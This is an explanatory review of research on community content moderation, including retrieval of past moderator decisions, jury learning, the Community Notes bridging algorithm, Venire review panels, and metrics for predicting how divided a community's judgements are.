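Written rules leave a lot to interpretation, and earlier decisions show how moderators have interpreted them. In October 2026, Mazzoni and Failla tested this on PluRule with two models, Jev and Laya, which choose from a list of answers instead of writing text. For each comment, they retrieved the five most similar comments from the same subreddit and the moderators' decisions on them. The table gives Jev's results when it could choose any of the subreddit's rules. Exact-match accuracy counts an answer as correct only if the model chooses the right rule, or chooses "no violation" when there is none.

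| | Rules only | Rules and past decisions |
|---|---|---|
| **Six largest communities** | | |
| Exact-match accuracy | 52.7% | 65.1% |
| Violations with the right rule named | 37.1% | 62.3% |
| Compliant comments left alone | 68.3% | 67.8% |
| **Full test set** | | |
| Exact-match accuracy | 48.4% | 53.6% |
| Violations with the right rule named | 35.3% | 43.9% |
| Compliant comments left alone | 61.4% | 63.2% |

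In the six largest communities, past decisions raised Jev's accuracy by 12.35 percentage points, entirely because it named the right rule more often. The gain on the full test set was smaller, at 5.20 points, partly because 1,128 subreddits, which make up about 40% of the test set, have only one violation each in the benchmark. The models had no earlier decisions to use for those subreddits, and they would have none for a new forum.

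Laya's accuracy fell by 1.4 points in the large communities and rose by 1.4 on the test set, so the benefit depends on the model. The reason Jev improved is also unclear. The retrieved decisions may have clarified what a rule means, or they may only have shown which rules the moderators cite most often. Retrieving five random decisions from the same subreddit instead would distinguish these explanations. In the large communities, the search excluded only the comment's own pair, so it could return decisions made after the comment, which a moderator would not have had.

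Another test suggests that examples can convey a standard without any written explanation. Mazzoni and Failla used sentences sorted under Facebook's 41 hate-speech policies. Jev's exact-match accuracy was 29.4% with the written policies alone. It was 52.5% with five past decisions, no written policies, and arbitrary codes in place of the policies' names. Part of that gain came from Jev having to choose only among the codes in the examples. When it had the full list and the written policies, adding past decisions still raised its accuracy to 51.6%.

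### What a bare label leaves out

A removal label alone doesn't show why moderators removed a comment. Moderators of r/halo removed one that began "i was disappointed when i got the halo console". Ye and colleagues suspect the moderators objected to the criticism, but a complaint about a console could also have been off-topic.

The phrase scores from Kim and colleagues' study recover some of the reasons for removal. The researchers split each comment into a random run of words and the remaining text, then trained a model to score the two parts separately so that the scores together predicted whether the comment was removed. Because the model was trained on fragments, it could also produce a usable removal score for a single phrase. In r/fantasyfootball, high-scoring phrases included "should I use" and "thinking about starting". The subreddit bans separate threads about a member's own team,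 so these phrases probably came from people asking for advice on whom to play. Averaging the scores of three-word fragments predicted removals with an AUC of 0.83, so short phrases contain much of what the local models learned.

Some models also probably relied on the word "mod" itself. Kim and colleagues had chatbots write 50 comments that mentioned a "mod" without criticising one, and 16 of 60 local models predicted removal for all 50. They suggest that many communities tolerate little discussion of moderators, because in 16% of subreddits more than 90% of the comments containing "mod" had been removed. But if they calculated these rates from their balanced data, the true rates would be much lower. A short note of the reason for each removal would help a developer check whether a model had learned what the moderators objected to or just a word that often appears with it.

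The surrounding conversation also affects whether a comment is allowed. A moderator can't judge "should I use him?" without knowing which thread it appeared in. In VASTU, adding the subreddit's name and description raised one trained language model's AUROC from 0.65 to 0.66, and adding the parent comment raised it to 0.71. On PluRule, GPT-5.2 gained only two to three points from seeing the discussion, the original post and its images. Developers should still save the parent comment, because doing so takes almost no effort.

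A single label also doesn't show how close the decision was, whereas a count of several people's labels does. A model's confidence can help decide which comments need a human moderator. In the six large communities, Jev's confidence was at least 80% for 45% of its decisions, and 79.5% of those were right, compared with 65.1% overall. But low confidence alone doesn't show that members disagree.

### Labels compared with rules and prompts

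Instead of labelling examples, a community could write keyword rules or describe its standard to a language model. *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) compared the three approaches in an early experiment. Thirty-seven people who couldn't program built filters for YouTube comments about gun control, with 15 minutes for each approach. Each person's filters were tested on 100 comments that person had already labelled.

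Prompts had the highest average F1, 0.14 above labels and about 0.11 above keyword rules, mainly because they caught more unwanted comments. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly. The prompts reached 95% of their best F1 within five minutes on average, then hardly improved, because people struggled to explain finer distinctions. Many resorted to pasting labelled examples into their prompts.

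Participants found labeling easiest when they could recognize an unwanted comment but couldn't describe what was wrong with it. They preferred to write prompts when they could put a general preference into words, and keyword rules when they wanted to avoid comments about a particular event.

The experiment doesn't show that descriptions contain more information than labels, because the prompts went to GPT-4 while the labels trained a much simpler classifier. Fifteen minutes of labelling also produces very little data, whereas VASTU's local models had up to 4,000 comments each. Prompting seems better when a community has few labels, and training seems to become a better option as it collects more. The participants were expressing their own preferences, so none of them had to describe a standard that other people shared.

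Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue against relying on a written policy in a prompt. Moderators discuss hard cases, hear appeals and adapt the rules as norms change, and they get better with practice. A community that hands its rules to a language model may lose this expertise and may start rewording the rules to suit the model. The instructions of the company that built the model also take priority over the community's prompt. Neumann and colleagues conclude that language models should only assist human moderators. The paper reports no experiment, and most of its argument applies equally to a classifier trained on labels, because a classifier can't hear appeals.

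Some evidence suggests that models apply written rules unreliably when the rules are unusually permissive. In *GMP*, Dong, She and colleagues (2026) had more than 20 language models judge the same 2,000 comments under different sets of rules. Under rules for shopping reviews that banned all insults, 72% of the comments that GPT-4.1 flagged were real violations, compared with 51% under rules for an esports chat that allowed most insults. Dong and colleagues suggest that the models react to offensive words even when the rules permit them.

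Some of that drop would occur anyway, because fewer comments break permissive rules. If a model catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 20% of acceptable comments, 80% of its flags are correct when half of the comments are violations, but only 50% are correct when a fifth are violations. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the average F1 by 0.03.

Android Authority (2026) reports that Reddit has tested a tool called Rules Hub in more than 700 communities. It uses language models to judge whether a post matches the intent of a rule, and moderators choose whether it flags posts or removes them. A community that uses such a tool still needs labels to find where the tool applies a rule differently than members would. Members could label a few hundred recent comments without seeing the tool's decisions, then compare their labels with those decisions.

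### When the standard changes

Labels describe what a community accepted when the labels were made. The moderators of r/unpopularopinion, for example, banned posts about politics and posts about the subreddit itself. *Subreddit R/unpopularopinion* (2019) reports that, according to one moderator, a third of posts had been about the subreddit before the ban. A model trained on labels from that time would have learned that these posts were acceptable.

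It is hard to say how often this happens. Ye and colleagues tracked written rules for seven and a half months and found that moderators edited fewer than 0.93% of them per week, or up to 48 edits a year for every 100 rules. Often the edits just fixed punctuation. *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* counts 4,717 large changes to the rulebooks of 2,281 subreddits over 12 years, including the creation or deletion of whole rulebooks. Relative to their number, rules about enforcement changed most, and rules on civility and off-topic posts changed least. This ranking is approximate because a language model sorted the rules into categories and matched human coders only 67% of the time.

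Benchmarks can hide changes in a community's standards over time. Kachwala and colleagues built PluRule by matching moderators' comments from before March 2023 to the rules in force in November 2025 and keeping only close matches, so it favours rules whose wording survived. VASTU uses only comments from 2016 and 2017 and doesn't separate training and test comments by date, so its scores don't show how well a model would predict what members like a year later.

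To check whether the standard has changed, a developer can compare the model's accuracy on last month's labels with its accuracy on held-out labels from the training period. If accuracy has dropped, the developer can ask members to relabel a sample of the old comments. If they now reject comments that they used to accept, the standard has changed. If their answers are much the same, the forum has probably moved on to subjects that the model hasn't seen. The developer should compare approval shares rather than individual answers, because people often contradict their own earlier labels even when the standard hasn't changed.

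A standard can also change because the membership changes, even if no one changes their mind. Suppose ten new members join the support forum and all agree with the four who want advice. In version 1 of the example, approval of reply A falls from 60% to 30%, and approval of reply B rises from 40% to 70%. Asking the original ten again would not reveal this change, so each round of labelling needs a fresh sample of current members.

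Recording each label's date and the wording of the rule at the time makes the dataset easier to correct when a rule changes. When r/unpopularopinion banned political posts, a developer could have discarded the old labels for those posts and kept the rest. A system that retrieves past decisions would stop using the discarded labels immediately, while a classifier trained on them would need to be retrained.

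## Models that keep separate viewpoints

The training methods described so far give each item one score, even when a forum splits six to four on it. Developers who store an annotator ID with every label can tell which labels came from the same person, which they can't do with anonymous comparisons. They can then model the annotators separately and decide later how to combine their views.

### Jury learning

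The model in *Jury Learning* (2022) predicts how a particular annotator would label a comment. Its input is the comment, the annotator's ID and any background information the annotator gave, such as age or politics. For each ID, the model learns a set of numbers that represents how that annotator tends to label comments.

The operator then specifies who should fill each seat on a jury, typically of twelve, for example six conservatives and six liberals. The software draws matching annotators at random, predicts each one's label and takes a majority vote. It repeats this with many juries of the same make-up and returns the decision of the median jury. It can also report how the juries split, for example that 85% of them called a comment toxic. Taking the median limits the effect of wrong predictions about a few jurors, but it gives less protection against errors that affect most of them.

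In version 1 of the support forum example, a jury with seven members who want sympathy and five who want advice always accepts reply A. If two of the members who want sympathy are replaced with members who want advice, the jury always rejects it, even though the model and its training data are the same.

The share of juries that accept a reply differs from the share of members who accept it. If 60% of a large community accepts a reply, about 75% of randomly drawn juries of 11 will accept it, and about 98% of juries of 101. An operator can better judge how divided members are from the individual predictions.

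### How Community Notes finds agreement across camps

Community Notes, formerly called Birdwatch, lets users of the social network X attach corrections or context to posts. Other users rate individual notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0), rather than comparing pairs of notes. Most people never rate most notes.

At first, a note succeeded if enough of its ratings were positive. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, put the cut-off at 84%. A camp that supplied most of a note's ratings could therefore get it displayed without help from anyone else. On 28 February 2022, the platform replaced this rule with a model that predicts the rating that user u gives note n:

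predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is the baseline, which reflects how generous ratings are overall.
- i_u is the rater term, which is higher for people who call most notes helpful.
- i_n is the note term, which is higher for notes that people rate well whatever their viewpoint.
- f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when both are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides.

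The algorithm learns all these numbers from the ratings alone, without using the text of the notes or any data on raters' politics. It chooses values that predict the ratings well, with a penalty on large values that is five times as heavy for the rater and note terms (0.15) as for the viewpoints (0.03). The model therefore attributes as much of the variation as it can to viewpoint, and a high note term means that people with different viewpoints found the note helpful (*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, 2026).

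We can apply this to the support forum. Suppose that earlier ratings have already set the baseline at 0.5, every rater term at zero, and the viewpoints at +1 for the six and −1 for the four. Fitting the remaining numbers to the version 2 labels, with the same penalties, gives:

| Reply | Approval share | Note term | Reply's viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| B | 100% | 0.49 | 0.00 |
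| C | 40% | 0.00 | −0.50 |

For reply A, the model predicts 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for each of the six and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for each of the four. Viewpoint explains all the approval A receives, so A's note term is zero. B has a high note term because both camps accept it. In version 1, where only the four accept B, B's numbers are the same as C's.

### The publication rule

In the core model, as Bertani and colleagues describe it, a note counts as helpful if its note term is at least 0.40 and as not helpful if it is −0.08 or lower. Notes in between need more ratings. A note must have at least five ratings, and a person must have rated at least ten notes before their ratings count. Reply B would pass the 0.40 threshold in version 2, but none of the three replies would in version 1.

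Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) report in *Two Fault Lines* that the system in use in 2026 also requires a note to have a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5 and a minimum surplus of helpful ratings. The system also combines the core model with others for particular topics and groups of users. X began piloting a new way of combining scores in November 2025, according to a public comment sent to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions.

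The limit on a note's viewpoint matters because the ratings alone don't determine which viewpoint counts as neutral. If we subtract 0.8 from everyone's viewpoint in the example, putting the six at 0.2 and the four at −1.8, and raise A's note term to 0.40, every predicted rating for A stays the same, but A now reaches the threshold. The two solutions differ only in their penalties. If 90% of raters belonged to A's camp, this shift would move most raters' viewpoints closer to zero, so the penalties could pull the neutral point towards the majority. The limit on a note's viewpoint helps to guard against this, since A's viewpoint of 0.5 is right at that limit.

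### What bridging changes, and what it misses

Bertani and colleagues compared contributors' ratings of each other's notes in the eight months before the switch and the seven months after. Contributors divided less neatly into two opposing blocks after the switch, with a measure of this division (1 is a perfect split) falling from 0.74 to 0.65. But the share of relationships between contributors that were negative rose from 32% to 39%. The number of raters also doubled, so the algorithm may not have caused these changes, although the researchers found a similar pattern among people who contributed in both periods.

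They also asked outsiders to judge 160 notes, half from each period. The later notes scored higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.155). Even a significant difference would not have shown that the new rule picks better notes, because the notes were sampled regardless of whether the algorithm had rated them helpful.

A single viewpoint axis can also miss a second dispute. Andreou and Sirivianos fitted the model with different numbers of axes and measured its typical error on held-out ratings. The error was 0.377 with no axes, 0.309 with one, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three. They interpret the first axis as left–right politics and the second as trust in institutions.

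Among heavily rated notes that barely divided raters politically, X had published 71.5% of those with the least disagreement on the second axis and 11.7% of those with the most. Adding the second axis would show that the notes with the most disagreement have strong support from one side, but it would not get more of them published under the current rule, because their note terms are low with either one axis or two. Members of a support forum might likewise agree about advice but disagree about swearing.

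Requiring agreement across camps also leaves many cases undecided. Bertani and colleagues cite research in which only about 13% of posts with at least one note displayed one, and notes appeared an average of 26 hours after the post. This may be acceptable for optional context, but a forum has to either leave a disputed comment up or take it down in the meantime. Its members would need to decide whether a comment stays up unless both camps object or comes down unless both approve.

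The rating system may also discourage dissent. New contributors can write notes only after enough of their ratings have matched the eventual consensus, and a filter removes raters who consistently diverge from it. Both rules can keep out careless raters. But they also give people a reason to predict the consensus instead of reporting their own view, so a project that wants to measure disagreement should avoid rewarding annotators for agreeing.

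### Sending disputes to a panel

Jury learning and Community Notes both use a formula to settle disagreements. Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Venire*, describe a tool that refers them to several Reddit moderators instead. Like jury learning, it predicts how each person would judge a comment. If m is the predicted share of moderators who would remove it, two moderators chosen at random will disagree with probability

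2m(1 − m)

This is 0.50 for an even split and 0.18 for a split of nine to one.

Venire's model predicts individual decisions, so it can learn from moderation logs, which usually have one decision per comment, as long as they record who made each decision. A model that predicted disagreement directly would have to learn from comments that several people had judged.

Koshy and colleagues first used a dataset of 107,620 comments, each with five toxicity ratings. They trained the model on most of them and simulated the system on the 15% set aside for testing (about 16,000). They took one rating as the initial decision. For comments that went to a panel, they added a second rating, and a third if the first two differed. The best strategy was to send a comment to a panel when the initial decision was furthest from the model's prediction of the majority view. With this strategy, sending just over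 30% of comments to a panel matched the majority of all five raters about as often as sending every comment.

Choosing the comments with the most predicted disagreement worked less well because a panel is less likely to correct a minority decision when the team is closely split. If the first moderator disagrees with the majority on a team split nine to one, there is an 81% chance that the next two moderators will both side with the majority and correct the decision. On a team split six to four, the chance is only 36%. Venire's best strategy is therefore good at catching decisions that most colleagues would reverse, but it does less to settle a real dispute. With a six-to-four split, a panel of three sides with the majority 65% of the time, compared with 60% for one moderator.

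A second test was closer to real moderation. Crowdworkers applied r/ChangeMyView's rule against rudeness, and each of the 3,280 training comments had a label from just one person. The system now had to send about 60% of comments to panels to get nearly the full benefit. The model and human predictors were both 62% accurate at predicting whether raters would broadly agree, but the reported precision and recall imply that always predicting agreement would have been about 61% accurate.

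Six moderators then tried the tool on real comments from r/ChangeMyView, which most of them didn't moderate. They usually started a panel when they were unsure or when the model's prediction contradicted their own decision. The study didn't test the tool in a working forum, where moderators also choose which cases to handle. A moderator who always leaves political arguments to colleagues gives the model no evidence of how they would judge those arguments.

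Some moderators worried about the extra work, and one said that a decision after three days would come too late to matter. A forum could limit both problems by reserving panels for appeals. Panels also produce several independent votes on the same difficult comment, which ordinary logs lack. Venire hides earlier votes from moderators until they have voted. But the votes of a moderator panel reflect the moderators' standard, so a forum that wants its members' standard should put members on the panel.

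### Do models trained on a group represent it?

Lerner, Dorner and colleagues (2024) found in *Whose Preferences?* that a model trained on a group's labels usually wasn't the best predictor of that group's judgements. They showed people pairs of similar, often toxic, comments that mentioned different groups, such as two religions, and asked whether it would be unfair to delete one comment and not the other. They then trained separate models on the answers from different groups of respondents, and one model on everyone's answers.

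The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on each of the two possible answers. Guessing would score 50%.

| Whose answers the model had to predict | Trained on the same group | Best model trained on another group | Trained on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 62.0% | 62.7% | 63.4% |
| Men | 59.8% | 60.7% | 60.4% |
| Non-White | 55.6% | 58.4% | 57.4% |
| White | 66.5% | 58.1% | 64.5% |
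| Under 38 | 60.5% | 55.0% | 60.0% |
| 38 and over | 59.1% | 62.9% | 66.0% |
| Democrats | 57.7% | 58.0% | 58.6% |
| Independents | 62.2% | 63.9% | 66.9% |
| Republicans | 58.9% | 58.8% | 60.3% |

A group's own model predicted that group's answers best only for White annotators and annotators under 38, and its lead for the under-38 group was tiny. Some groups' answers were easier to predict whichever model the researchers used.

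The experiment is weaker evidence about community standards than the table suggests. The researchers had too few personal opinions to train on, so they trained the models on people's guesses about what the average American would say. These two kinds of answer can differ considerably. Annotators aged 38 and over had 15% lower odds than younger annotators of personally saying that the two comments could be treated differently, but 27% higher odds of saying that the average American would think so.

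Before each test, Lerner and colleagues also adjusted the model's cut-off using answers from the group being predicted. A model trained on a lenient group could therefore be adapted to a strict one, which removed an advantage that the strict group's own model might have had. Strictness may be much of what separates the groups. The models trained on everyone also had more data, so their lead over most of the group models is unsurprising.

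Lerner and colleagues got better results by combining the votes of all the group models. This ensemble beat the model trained on everyone for eight of the nine groups, with no clear difference for people under 38. They suggest the ensemble may reduce the influence of groups that supplied more labels. But combining several models often improves accuracy even if they are all trained on labels from the same people. Comparing this ensemble with an ensemble of models trained on everyone's labels would show how much of the gain came from separating the groups.

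A developer needs to test a group's model on new labels from that group, and keep it only if it beats a model trained on everyone's labels. Individual annotators' IDs may also be more useful than their group membership. Koshy and colleagues note that demographic information added little to the jury learning model in a test on toxicity, which is consistent with the low agreement within demographic groups in Ali and colleagues' study. Women don't share a single view that a jury seat labelled "woman" could represent, so *Jury Learning* shows operators where each juror falls within their group's range of views.

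### Sparse labels and privacy

Modelling individual annotators requires enough labels from each one. If someone accepts 10 of the 20 comments they label, a 95% confidence interval for their approval rate runs from roughly 28% to 72%, which is too wide to show whether they are strict or lenient. Those 20 labels are even less informative about their views on a particular kind of joke.

When an annotator has given few labels, models borrow information from other people, which can make annotators look more alike than they are. The penalties in the Community Notes model, for example, pull raters with few ratings towards the neutral point. Andreou and Sirivianos found that raters' political viewpoints formed one cluster when everyone was included, but two when only people with at least 50 ratings were. A developer who saw only the first result could conclude that the community had no camps.

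Small communities also have too few ratings per item. Notes in Greek had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and X published 7.8% of Greek notes, compared with 10.9% of all notes. After Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings, the rate for Greek notes rose to 11.7%. A small forum could ask every annotator to label the same few dozen disputed comments, in addition to a random selection, to make the annotators easier to compare.

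Linking a person's labels also creates a privacy risk, even without names. The main Community Notes axis tracks left–right politics closely enough that someone's ratings can suggest their political views. Labels from a support forum could reveal something about a member's health. Background details make people easier to identify, especially when combined. In Lerner and colleagues' data, only five annotators were non-White Republican women aged 38 or over.

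A project can reduce the privacy risk by using random IDs, storing the list that links them to accounts separately, and collecting only the background details it will use. *Jury Learning*'s interface does not let users draw jurors from groups with too few annotators. This minimum is there for statistical reasons, but it also protects privacy. Developers should also avoid publishing predicted votes under people's names, since those people did not cast them.

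### Who chooses the jury

*Jury Learning* has the developer choose the jury, and argues that this is better than letting the majority in a dataset decide by default. This makes the choice visible, but it also lets someone try several juries and keep the one that gives the answers they wanted.

Community Notes has no jury to choose, but its designers also made choices about whose views count when they set the threshold, the number of axes and the rules for excluding raters. These choices are harder for members to recognise than the choice of a jury.

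Members could agree on the make-up of the jury before seeing its decisions, and publish that make-up with their reasons. The developer could then run a few other reasonable juries on the same comments. If they all reach the same verdict on a comment, the choice of jury hardly matters for it. If reassigning two seats changes the verdict, the comment is a good candidate for review by a panel of real members.

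### Scoring predictions of a divided community

Comparing the predicted split of labels with the actual one is a better test of these models than accuracy against the majority's label, which doesn't distinguish a 51% majority from a unanimous one. Total variation distance measures how much of the predicted distribution would have to move to match the actual one. If 60% of members accept a reply and the model predicts 75%, the distance is 0.15.

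For ratings on a scale, Wasserstein distance also accounts for how far the predicted ratings are from the actual ones. Suppose everyone rates a reply 4 out of 5, but the model predicts that 20% of people will give one other rating. The total variation distance is 0.2 whatever that other rating is. The Wasserstein distance is 0.2 if the other rating is 5 and 0.6 if it is 1.

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small language model to match the distribution of answers to political survey questions. On questions held back from training, the average Wasserstein distance between the predicted and real distributions fell from 0.22 to 0.13. Jo used cross-entropy as the training loss, which is log loss averaged over the real distribution of answers. For example, if 60% of members accept a reply, the loss is 0.67 when the model predicts 60%,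 0.73 when it predicts 75% and 0.98 when it predicts 90%.

With few labels per item, the observed split is unreliable. A model that correctly predicted 60% would still have an average total variation distance of about 0.17 from the split among five randomly chosen members, and about 0.06 from the split among 50. Log loss on individual labels avoids this problem because its average over many labels is lowest when the predicted shares are right, even when each item has few labels.

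A model can also predict the overall split correctly without predicting which annotators are on each side. In the support forum, giving all ten annotators a 60% chance of accepting reply A matches the approval share. The log loss is 0.51 for each of the six who accepted it and 0.92 for each of the four who didn't. A model that gave each person's real answer a probability of 95% would have a loss of 0.05 for everyone. The developer should therefore report the loss for each group as well as overall, using labels that were not used to form the groups.

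### How many people is a model worth?

Losses are hard to interpret on their own. In 2021, Paul Resnick and colleagues proposed survey equivalence, which measures a model's performance by how many people's labels we would need to predict another person's label as well as the model does.

Suppose that 90% of members accept half of a forum's replies, and 10% accept the other half. We ask some members about a reply, then use their answers to predict what one more member will say. If we combine the answers in the best possible way, the average log loss is:

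| Members asked | Log loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.35 |
| No limit | 0.33 |

A model with a loss of 0.39 on the same replies predicts members' views better than a panel of two members but worse than a panel of three. It therefore also does better than one randomly chosen member, which is the relevant comparison if the forum usually lets one moderator decide. The model is not a good substitute if the forum uses panels of five.

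The loss never reaches zero, because one member in ten always disagrees with the rest. The disagreement deconvolution described earlier showed a similar limit on the performance of toxicity classifiers.

The result also depends on which replies the developer includes. If exactly 60% of members accepted each reply, anyone who knew that figure would have a loss of 0.67, and asking more members about a reply wouldn't lower it. A high score across the whole forum could come mostly from easy cases, so the developer should calculate survey equivalence separately for disputed replies.

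Developers should also compare a model with human annotators separately for each camp. To test how well a model captures the view of the four people who want advice, a developer can check whether it predicts their labels as well as asking others who share their view would. In version 1 of the example, asking one of the four is enough to predict the other three perfectly, while a model that predicts the forum's overall approval share for everyone does worse than guessing on reply A.
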